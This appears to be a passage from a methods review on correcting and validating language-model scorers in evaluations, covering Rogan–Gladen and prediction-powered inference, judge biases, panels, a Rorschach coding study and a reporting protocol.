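|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 points |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |

The scorer raises the raw rates of weak respondents and lowers those of strong ones, so a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 6. This factor of 0.6 is q1 + q0 − 1, known as Youden's index, or J. A perfect scorer has a J of 1. A scorer with a J of 0 passes good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good.

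### Reversing the calculation

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, solving the formula for θ recovers the true rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1) = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 as a way to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model scorers. They estimate the sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, which adds uncertainty, and they include that uncertainty in the confidence interval. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

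variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the scorer has read, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of truly failing and truly passing answers in the calibration sample. With 1,000 answers in the test and 100 of each kind in the calibration sample, the corrected 95% interval in the example runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. An interval calculated from the raw rate alone is narrower, from 0.57 to 0.63, but misses the true rate. In simulations with this scorer and these sample sizes, Lee and colleagues found that the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of θ, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

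Substantially narrowing the corrected interval would require more human scores. Having the model score more answers would barely help, because about three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration sample.

### How many answers do people have to score?

Lee and colleagues give a case in which about 200 human-scored answers are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1. The case is unusually easy because the raw rate is 0.30, which this scorer would produce if every answer were wrong. The corrected rate is therefore about 0, and since a rate cannot be negative, roughly half of the interval is cut off. Even with this shortening, their published formula gives a length of about 0.13 for 200 answers and requires about 360 for a length of 0.1, so the 200 may refer to each kind of answer. When half of the answers deserve to pass, as in the example above, the formula requires about 640 for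 the same length.

The number of answers people must score also depends on the mix of passes and failures. If a respondent passes 90% of the stories, people have to score about 1,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100 failures. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten passes and ten failures, then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty, but nobody knows which answers truly fail until a person has read them. Choosing extra answers because the scorer failed them would distort the estimates of sensitivity and specificity unless the researcher adjusted for it.

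If people scored a random sample of the respondent's answers and the researcher ignored the scorer, about 380 human scores would give an interval of the same length as the correction gives with 640. Lee and colleagues worked out that when the true rate is 50% and the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 0.85 for their correction to do better than this alternative. None of the seven scorers they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies, was accurate enough. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1 mini, which newer models have since replaced, was accurate enough.

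### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same human scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity, only the scorer's average error:

corrected average = scorer's average for all answers − (scorer's average − human average in the calibration sample)

For example, people score 200 randomly chosen answers from the 1,000. If the scorer passes 120 of them and the human raters pass 100, the scorer's pass rate is 10 percentage points too high, and the researcher subtracts 10 points from the raw pass rate of 60%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents this as an alternative to building a better scorer. The researcher accepts that the scorer is biased, and additional machine-scored answers make the estimate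 more precise without adding bias.

A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much weight the scorer deserves:

corrected average = human average + λ × (scorer's average for the other answers − scorer's average in the calibration sample)

With λ = 0 the scorer has no influence, and with λ = 1 the result is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The method uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For a useless scorer that λ is close to 0, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human scores. The Rogan–Gladen estimator instead divides by J, which is near 0 for a useless scorer, so it magnifies small errors.

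For the scorer in the example, with a true rate of 50% and unlimited machine-scored answers, the approximate number of human scores needed for a 95% interval of length 0.1 is:

| Method | Human scores needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with equal numbers of passing and failing answers | 640 |
| Human scores alone | 380 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 290 |
| PPI++ | 240 |

With PPI++, each human score is as informative as 1.6 human scores used alone. The formula for this gain is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the scorer's verdicts and the human ones, here about 0.61. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showed that prediction-powered inference cannot exceed this gain. A scorer would need a correlation of 0.87 with the human raters to cut the number of human scores needed to a quarter.

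Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples unless the scorer is perfect. They also tested the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 human votes between pairs of chatbots. The scorers were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, both since replaced, and a random tenth of each set served as the calibration sample. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in length for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the possible range of 0 to 1.

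Yet the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration sample would have given intervals of about 0.23 to 0.26 on their own. Correction can keep a weak scorer from biasing the estimate, but it can't make the scorer's verdicts informative. These scorers' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, too low to add anything useful.

### What the corrections assume

Prediction-powered inference is precise, but its calibration sample has to represent the answers that the researcher wants to score. The safest way to ensure this is to draw the sample at random from those answers. Suppose the researcher instead reuses an old sample in which 75% of the answers deserved to pass. At that rate, the scorer's two kinds of error cancel out, so its average error in the old sample is zero. Prediction-powered inference would then leave the new respondent's estimated pass rate at 60%, although the true rate is 50%.

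The Rogan–Gladen estimator would still give 50%, because it allows the pass rate to change and assumes only that the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues recommend it because they consider this assumption realistic when the scorer and its prompt are the same for both sets of answers. But they acknowledge that the length or style of the answers may affect the scorer's errors. If a scorer accepts more wrong answers when they are long, its specificity will be lower for a respondent who writes long answers. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers and combining the results. This works only if the researcher knows which features matter and has enough human scores for each group.

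A random human-scored sample of the respondent's own answers avoids both problems, because prediction-powered inference is then unbiased whatever causes the scorer's errors. Corrections based on other answers have no such guarantee. Lin subtracted the average error in one set of depression interviews from the scores in the next, and the scorers then flagged too few people.

### From pass or fail to rating scales

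Prediction-powered inference also applies directly to ratings. If a scorer gives the replies in the calibration sample an average of 4.6 for empathy and human raters give the same replies 3.9, the researcher subtracts 0.7 from the scorer's average for all replies. But a constant shift describes the errors only crudely when the scorer uses the scale unevenly. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the average human rating that corresponds to each of the scorer's ratings. A scorer's 5 might correspond to a human average of 4.2, and its 4 to 3.9. In their simulations, this method gave shorter confidence intervals than a constant shift when the relationship between the scorer's ratings and human ratings was not a straight line, and the intervals from both methods contained the true average about as often as they should.

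When a rubric has more than two scores, the Rogan–Gladen approach needs a table of probabilities instead of two error rates. For a rubric with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the table shows how often the scorer gives each score to answers that deserve a 0, a 1 or a 2. This table has six independent numbers, and one for a seven-point scale such as SCORS-G would have 42.

Lee and colleagues simulated a six-category scale with 1,000 items, a scorer that overused the middle categories and a calibration sample of 200. One middle category truly applied to 250 items. The scorer's count was 312, and the corrected count was 265. For the lowest category, which applied to 50 items, the correction changed the count from 40 to 54. The correction helped little for the other middle category, which applied to 300 items, because it changed an overestimate of 22 to an underestimate of 20. Only about ten of the 200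 calibration items would be expected to fall in the lowest category, so the correction there is based on very little data. Lee and colleagues recommend merging rare categories or restricting the table, for example by assuming that the scorer is never wrong by more than a point or two.

For most psychological ratings, prediction-powered inference is the more practical choice, because a study usually reports average ratings and not the full distribution.

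### Comparing two respondents

Many studies want to know which of two models did better. Continuing the example, suppose that a second model, B, also gives 500 good answers out of 1,000. Its wrong answers are more persuasive than those of the first model, A, so the scorer's specificity on them is only 0.5. The scorer passes 450 of B's good answers and 250 of its bad ones, for a raw rate of 70%. To save human scores, the researcher corrects both models with the error rates measured on A's answers:

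| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Raw pass rate | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The correction is right for A, but it increases the false gap from 10 to 17 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why. When two respondents share a calibration sample, the specificity in the numerator cancels out, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J:

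θB − θA = (pB − pA) / J = 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 0.17

If J is positive, a shared correction therefore widens the gap between two respondents without changing which one scores higher. The widening is justified when the scorer makes the same errors on both respondents' answers, because it undoes the shrinkage in the raw rates. If the errors differ, the correction also enlarges the bias. Fiedler shows that PPI++ does not avoid this problem, because it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator when adapted to a shared calibration sample.

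Fiedler tested the problem on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The respondents were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, both since replaced. The scorer read a respondent's reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the true scores, so it played the part of the human raters. A third of the questions formed the calibration sample. These are the results for the 717 biology questions with Mistral Large as the scorer:

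| | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Raw scores | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen2.5's error rates for both | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate error rates | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++, with separate calibration | 0.807 | 0.658 | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

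Gemma 3 was better than Qwen2.5, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, and the true difference lay well outside the interval. The raw scores had already ranked Gemma 3 lower, and the correction more than doubled the error. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. A preference for related models does not explain this gap, because the other scorer, Gemma 4 31B, showed nearly the same gap against Gemma 3, a model from its own family.

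Separate calibration removed the confident mistake, but the Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to be useful because the scorer's J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09. PPI++ got the direction right with the same total number of known answers as the shared correction, but its estimate was three times too large. Fiedler divided the questions only once, so chance differences between the calibration and test questions may partly explain these results.

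Fiedler recommends reporting J for each respondent, with a confidence interval for the difference between respondents, as a warning sign. In biology, the difference was clear. On the mathematics questions, the interval for Mistral Large included zero (−0.253 to +0.016), but the shared correction still turned Gemma 3's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 points. PPI++ with separate calibration gave a deficit of 0.9 points, with an interval that included the true difference. Finding no difference in the scorer's errors in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

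### Better respondents can make more convincing mistakes

Persuasive errors like Model B's can also occur in real evaluations. Li had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, all since replaced, judge whether 35 coding agents had fixed 250 software problems. Running the software's tests showed which fixes worked. On the same problems, the scorers accepted failed fixes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the less capable half. Among four web-browsing agents, all 15 automatic evaluators were more likely to accept failures from the strongest agent and less likely to accept failures from the weakest.

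Li then corrected the scores of new versions of the coding agents with the error rates from the previous version, much as a psychologist might reuse a calibration sample when a company updates its chatbot. The average error in the measured difference between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. For the web agents, the average error rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points when one agent's calibration was reused for another. Some of the increase for the coding agents is noise, because J was sometimes close to zero. Simulations for the web agents showed that noise alone could not explain their increase.

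Scoring a fresh sample of both versions avoids the problem, but the scorer's verdicts then add little precision. With 80 coding problems whose outcomes were known for both versions, adding the verdicts shortened the interval for the difference by only 5%. One reason is that two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same problems. Only the problems on which they differ help to distinguish them, which leaves less for the scorer to predict. The same difficulty would probably arise with similar language models taking the same theory-of-mind test.

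### A scorer of counselling sessions

Psychological ratings show the same kind of uneven error. *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its own AI counsellor with Qwen3-Max, a general-purpose model, and TheraMind, another counselling system. Google's Gemini 3, since replaced by newer models, and two graduate students with training in psychology rated 522 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 on the counsellor's ethics, interaction, interventions and perception of the client's feelings, giving 2,088 ratings each.

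| Counsellor | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Gemini 3's average | Gemini 3 minus rater A | Gemini 3 minus rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsychAgent | 4.30 | 4.37 | 4.30 | +0.009 | −0.066 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.94 | 4.02 | 4.04 | +0.096 | +0.014 |
| TheraMind | 3.74 | 3.65 | 3.57 | −0.170 | −0.076 |
| All ratings | | | | −0.022 | −0.043 |

Gemini 3 scored Qwen3-Max slightly higher than rater A did and TheraMind clearly lower. It still did very well by the usual standards, with weighted kappas of 0.770 and 0.877 with the human raters, whose kappa with each other was 0.675. Its average difference from rater A was only −0.022 because the higher and lower scores largely offset each other, so a researcher who looked only at that average would see nothing to correct.

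The −0.170 is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 3 and rater A gave different scores about a fifth of the time, nearly always by one point. For TheraMind's 174 dialogues, that implies a standard error of at most about 0.035, even if the errors in a dialogue's four ratings were perfectly correlated.

The uneven errors matter most for the gap between Qwen3-Max and TheraMind, which was 0.20 points in rater A's scores, 0.38 in rater B's and 0.47 in Gemini 3's. Adding the overall correction of 0.022 to both averages would leave Gemini 3's gap at 0.47. Correcting each counsellor's average separately would reduce it to 0.20 if rater A supplied the calibration scores, or to 0.38 if rater B did, so the choice of human rater matters almost as much as the correction. A calibration sample can only move a scorer towards the people who scored the sample, which is a good reason to use several raters.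 Both raters and Gemini 3 put the counsellors in the same order, so the ranking in this study does not depend on any correction.

### From human-written to model-written answers

If a group of people replaces model A in the worked example, the study compares people with a language model. A researcher validates the scorer on the human answers, finds a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and applies the correction to both groups. If the language model's wrong answers are more polished, so that the scorer's specificity on them is 0.5, the study will report that the model understood 67% of the stories and the people 50%. Both actually understood 50%, so the difference would come entirely from the scorer.

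A study of short stories by Tutone and colleagues gives reason to expect errors in this direction. The model's scores favoured machine-written stories by 0.26 points more than human readers' scores did. A correction based only on the human-written stories would leave that excess in place.

Validation on human-written answers shows that a scorer can apply the rubric to answers of that kind. The Rogan–Gladen estimator also requires the scorer's errors to stay the same when a language model writes the answers, which this validation cannot show. Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample of the model's own answers, and human answers are not such a sample. The example stories that Dzega and colleagues used to check their scorers were all told by people, so they cannot be used to correct the scores of the 15 models tested.

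A direct way to correct the scores is to have people score some of each respondent's answers. If a scorer's errors on single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, 54 human-scored answers per respondent are enough to estimate the scorer's average error for that respondent to within about 0.2 points with 95% confidence. Comparing 15 models would then require 810 human ratings on each dimension, which removes much of the reason for automating the scoring.

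Sharing calibration data among similar respondents would require fewer human-scored answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that corrects a scorer for many overlapping groups of answers at once, including answers from the scorer's own model family. In tests on pairwise comparisons, it reduced errors even for groups that the researchers had not specified. The method still needs human judgements that cover the relevant kinds of answers, and the tests did not include ratings on a psychological scale.

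Checking first whether the scorer's errors differ between respondents also requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between specificities of 0.7 and 0.5, a researcher needs about 90 truly failing answers from each respondent. Models that nearly always pass a test may not produce that many.

Without human scores for the models' answers, a researcher can still calculate how uneven the scorer's errors would have to be to create the observed gap. If two groups have the same true pass rate, the gap between their raw rates cannot exceed the difference in the scorer's sensitivity or the difference in its specificity, whichever is larger. The 24-point difference in sensitivity that Fiedler measured could easily produce a false gap of 10 points between people and a language model. A false gap of 50 points would require sensitivity or specificity to differ by at least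 50 points between the two groups.

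## Which scoring procedures make the scores more trustworthy?

Correcting average scores after the scoring is done requires human scores for every respondent, so researchers also look for scoring procedures that need less correction. They can improve the prompt, score each answer several times, combine several scorers, avoid using a model to score respondents related to it, or pass doubtful answers to a person. Each procedure targets a different error. Most of the experiments compared pairs of chatbot answers, so their results apply only partly to psychological tests.

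### Rubrics, examples and reasoning

Soumik tried several strategies on the same 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. People had already picked the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each scorer agreed with the human judgment. Newer models have since replaced all five scorers.

| Scorer | Minimal prompt | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Both orders | All three combined |
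|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 65.5 |

The combination clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and probably Llama. It made no detectable difference to the other two, although a study of this size can miss gains of less than four or five points. Some of the benefit may come from judging each pair in both orders and declaring a tie when the verdicts differ, which isn't possible when a scorer reads one answer at a time. But on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better, this step lowered agreement for all five models, by up to 11 points, because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

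The rubric alone changed agreement by only −1 to +2 points. It was a general rubric, with ratings for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about psychological rubrics, which specify the answers that earn each score.

A prompt that improves agreement can make a particular bias worse. The scorers already differed in whether they favoured long answers. With the combined strategy, Claude Sonnet 4's length bias score went from −0.12, a slight preference for shorter answers, to +0.14, and GPT-4o's went from −0.04 to +0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash also moved further towards long answers, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro moved away. These scores come from 50 pairs, so small changes mean little, but the shifts are a reason to repeat any bias test after changing the prompt.

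Scored examples in the prompt can show a model how people use the scale. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave four models from 2024 four examples each. On ratings of text summaries, the models' correlations with human raters rose from 0.42–0.52 to 0.57–0.60. The results were less consistent when models judged the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, a task closer to psychology. The examples raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 55% to 66% but lowered GPT-4o's from 65% to 55%. Asking models to reason before giving a verdict made performance worse in 45% of cases.

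Rating one trait per prompt is meant to reduce the halo effect, in which a scorer's rating of one trait influences its ratings of others. In Sunkavalli's essay study, it roughly halved this carry-over. It doesn't reduce leniency, because a scorer can be equally lenient in every prompt. It also requires more scoring, since rating eight traits separately would have increased Dzega and colleagues' 11,340 rounds to 90,720.

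### Scoring the same answer again

Suppose a scorer is half a point too lenient on average, and its scores vary randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The typical (root-mean-square) error of a single score is √(0.5² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.64 points. Averaging four runs halves the random part, which lowers the typical error to 0.54. A thousand runs would lower it to 0.50 and no further, because averaging does not reduce the leniency.

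Scorers can also misread particular answers in the same way on every run. If the errors of k scores correlate at r, a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of independent scores that their average is worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly a model's errors correlate across repeated votes on the LLMBar benchmark. Each model voted up to five times, with settings that made its output more random than usual. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models, which newer ones have since replaced, so five votes were equivalent to at most 1.05 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model tested was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. For the MiniMax M2 models, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.4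 independent ones.

Averaging repeated ratings helps more when a scorer is unstable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports an ICC of 0.58 for single ratings by GPT-4o mini, and averaging five such ratings would raise it to about 0.87. But this ICC measures only the model's agreement with itself.

### Panels of different models

Different models should make different mistakes, which a panel can cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far this works with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct.

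The nine models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so their votes were equivalent to only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6. Kohli estimated that the majority vote would have been correct on about 94% of the items if the models had kept the same error rates but erred independently. The panel's actual accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of sentences, the best member was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel.

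This comparison slightly understates the value of panels, since Kohli could identify the best member only by using the human answers. The nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel did 4.5 percentage points better than a member chosen at random. A panel therefore gives a researcher without human scores some protection against picking a bad scorer, but none against a bias that all members share. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although this was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the items.

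More sophisticated ways of combining votes have the same limit. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models compared each other's answers, and a small neural network adjusted how much each verdict counted. The network's inputs included how much each answer resembled the judge's own, and it was trained to match the average view of all the judges. On 100 new questions, this reduced the spread between judges by up to 63% and raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges favour long answers, the average view will too, and training towards it could reinforce the bias.

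### Excluding relatives and hiding authors

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scorers favour related models, using older Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models. No model judged its own text. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers had different models judge the same answers. Qwen answers, for example, won 62.0% of their comparisons when a Qwen model judged them and 54.4% when the other families did, counting ties as half a win.

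All four model families showed an advantage for text from related models, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for human judgements of quality did not reduce it. Much of the advantage may come from familiarity, since the judges assigned related models' text about twice the probability per token that they assigned other text. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated advantage by 61%.

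Excluding scorers from a respondent's own model family removes this advantage, but it can make scores less comparable if different respondents lose different scorers. If three scorers give equally good answers 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5 points, a respondent related to the most lenient scorer averages 3.75, while one related to the harshest averages 4.25. The rule creates a half-point gap between two equally good respondents. It is safer to use the same scorers for everyone and to choose them from families with no respondents in the study. Even then, shared training data may link a scorer to a respondent.

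Hiding the author's name removes the labeling effect that Chae and colleagues found. Showing the real names is not a reliable alternative. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which showing names made large models favor their own answers less but made smaller models favor theirs more.

Style can still reveal the author or influence the score directly. Researchers can easily remove headings, bold type and bullet points from every answer before scoring. This may help more with explanations than with picture stories, because in Soumik's tests the preference for formatted text ranged from +0.40 to +1.00 for factual questions and from −0.45 to +0.40 for creative writing. Removing formatting leaves wording and fluency unchanged, and rewriting answers to disguise these could change the answers' meaning.

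### The Rorschach study

A procedure that combines several safeguards still needs to be tested on new answers. *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment* (Pimentel and Meyer, 2026, in the journal *Assessment*) is a good example to follow. In the Rorschach test, people look at ten inkblots and say what each might be, and trained assessors apply many codes to the responses. Pimentel and Meyer automated one code, morbid content, which covers damaged objects ("a butterfly with a broken wing") and sad ones ("a sad dog").

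The researchers kept the development of the scorer strictly separate from its final test. They developed it on 30 responses with morbid content and 30 without, all from an existing collection. Morbid content is rare, and the even split kept that rarity from inflating the models' accuracy. Three of the nine models could not follow the required format or were too unreliable. GPT-4.1 agreed most closely with the assessors, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because it was 80% cheaper. Newer models have since replaced both.

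The researchers then read the disagreements and revised the prompt. With early versions, the model assigned the code to any fire or explosion, so they added a rule that something must be damaged. They limited "blood" to cases that imply an injury, and told the model to distinguish a sad object from a person who feels sad about it. The model also applied some examples too literally, so the final prompt described them as illustrations. The model scored each response in a new session and had to give a reason before its decision.

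With the prompt fixed, GPT-4.1 mini scored the records of 84 patients from a hospital service in Chicago three times. The records contained 2,176 responses in their natural mix. The table compares the results with human benchmarks. The human kappas come from *An Examination of Interrater Reliability for Scoring the Rorschach Comprehensive System*, by Meyer, Hilsenroth and colleagues, and the human ICCs come from four samples that Schneider and colleagues reviewed.

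| | GPT-4.1 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an assessor on single responses (kappa) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.81 for students, 0.90 for experienced raters |
| Agreement with an assessor on patients' totals (ICC) | 0.94–0.95 | 0.78–0.94 |
| Correlation of totals with five scales of distress | 0.59–0.71 | 0.54–0.65 |

The model did worse than students on single responses, but its totals were as good as those of experts. Both results can be true because errors partly cancel in a total, where a false alarm offsets a miss for the same patient. The assessors had found morbid content about 202 times. The published rates imply that the model missed about 40 of these and flagged about 65 other responses, or roughly 1.25 errors per patient. If the errors fall independently, the model's total and the assessor's would differ with a standard deviation of about √1.25 ≈ 1.1 points. The patients' totals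 had a standard deviation of about 3, so differences of this size imply an ICC of about 0.93.

The high ICC therefore provides little information about any single response. If the spread between patients were half as large and the errors stayed the same, the ICC would be only about 0.7. Language models that give similar answers could easily produce a spread that narrow.

The last row of the table gives evidence of outside validity. The patients had also completed the MMPI-2, a long self-report questionnaire, and the model's totals predicted their scores on its scales of depression, anxiety and related distress at least as well as the assessors' totals did. The correlations are unusually high because earlier research had selected these patients for responding in a similar style to both tests. That selection doesn't bias the comparison between model and assessor, since both scored the same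 people. Pimentel and Meyer don't treat the model's slightly higher correlations as proof that it scores better, because self-reported distress doesn't define morbid content.

Refusals left some responses unscored here too. The provider's content filter blocked several dozen at first, and four or five in each run still had no score after the researchers had the filter turned off. All the responses came from people, so a researcher who wanted to score a language model's inkblot descriptions would need a new final test.

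### Sending uncertain answers to people

Disagreement within a panel of models can help people decide which answers to read themselves. In Kohli's first set of 1,000 items, the nine models agreed on 319. People would have had to judge the other 681, partly because Kohli chose many items on which people themselves disagree. Even so, 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts (9%) were wrong, and no person would have seen them. If the models' errors were independent, all nine would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Kohli also mentions a method by Jung and colleagues that uses a single model's confidence to select cases for review and offers mathematical guarantees.

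Pimentel and Meyer suggest a quicker scheme, in which an assessor checks only the two to four responses per patient that the model has flagged. This saves a lot of reading and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the responses the model missed. In their data, the assessors counted an average of 2.4 morbid responses per patient and the model about 2.7. The model correctly flagged about 80% of the assessors' 2.4, so about 1.9 would remain after the check, which is further from the assessors' average than the model's original count. Checking a random sample of the unflagged responses as well would show the size of this shortfall.

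### When may a model replace a human rater?

Researchers can decide whether to use a scorer by comparing it with human raters in the alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 answers.

The procedure leaves out one rater at a time. For each answer, it checks whether the model's score or the omitted rater's score is closer to the remaining raters' scores. Suppose three experts and a model score 100 explanations of Strange Stories. With one expert left out, the model is closer to the other two on 15 answers, the omitted expert is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. The model is at least as good on 80% of answers, and the expert on 85%. A statistical test checks whether the model's disadvantage, here 5 percentage points, is reliably smaller than an allowance for the cost of human work. The model "wins" against an expert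 if it passes this test, and it may replace human raters if it wins against at least half of them. The procedure corrects for running several tests.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 points for experts, 15 for other skilled raters and 10 for crowdworkers. In the example, the model would beat the omitted expert, because 5 is reliably below 20. It would fail with the crowdworkers' allowance, because 100 answers are too few to tell 5 from 10. A pass therefore means that the loss is probably small enough to accept for the savings, not that the model is as good as an expert. Readers may disagree about whether the loss is acceptable.

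The results vary within a single task. On the replies to queer teenagers, all six models from 2024 passed for sensitivity, but none passed for four of the ten qualities rated. Those four mostly required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A researcher who uses SCORS-G would therefore need to run the test separately for each of its eight dimensions.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test for studies in which different people rate different answers. This version repeatedly draws three human scores per answer, replaces one with the model's score and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. By default, disagreement may grow by up to a tenth, so if the human raters have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, the mixed group's alpha must reliably stay above 0.56. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement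 is below 0.2, because even random scores can pass when agreement is near zero.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 35% of model-dataset combinations passed when models were prompted to give their reasoning, and 47% passed when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gemini 4 has since replaced, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. The task mattered more than the prompt. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed on it almost perfectly (0.90).

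Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the human raters. A passing result on the pooled answers can also hide errors that differ between respondents.

### A protocol for scoring one model with another

Take a study in which five language models each answer 200 theory-of-mind questions worth 0 to 2 points, and the researchers want to compare their averages. Before collecting the answers, they should fix:

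- the smallest difference between two averages that would matter, say 0.3 points
- a rubric with borderline examples, and a separate prompt for each trait if there are several
- three scorers from different companies, the same three for every respondent and, if possible, from families that supply none of the respondents
- the exact model versions and settings, with each answer in a new conversation and without its author's name or formatting
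- the rules for combining scores and for handling refusals and unreadable output
- the standard that the scorers must meet, such as passing the alternative annotator test, and what happens if they fail.

Researchers can develop the prompt on about 60 answers to pilot questions, with equal numbers scored 0, 1 and 2, and check whether padding, tone or polish changes the scores. At this stage, they can also quickly check whether the scores stay consistent when they reword the prompt. After that, they leave the prompt unchanged.

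For the final test, three trained human raters independently score the same 55 randomly chosen answers from each respondent, 275 in all, without knowing who wrote them. At a minute per answer, the 825 ratings take just under 14 hours. If a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 55 answers are enough to estimate the scorer's average error for one respondent to within about 0.13 points, and the difference in average error between two respondents to within about 0.19. The study can therefore detect a difference of 0.3 points, but probably not one of 0.1.

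The report should contain:

- the agreement among the human raters beside the scorers' agreement with them, for single answers
- a table of human scores against model scores, so that readers can see which errors occur
- the average that each scorer gave each respondent, which would reveal favouritism
- raw and corrected averages with confidence intervals
- the correlation between the scorers' errors
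- the number of missing scores for each respondent and scorer
- the full prompts, dates and raw outputs.

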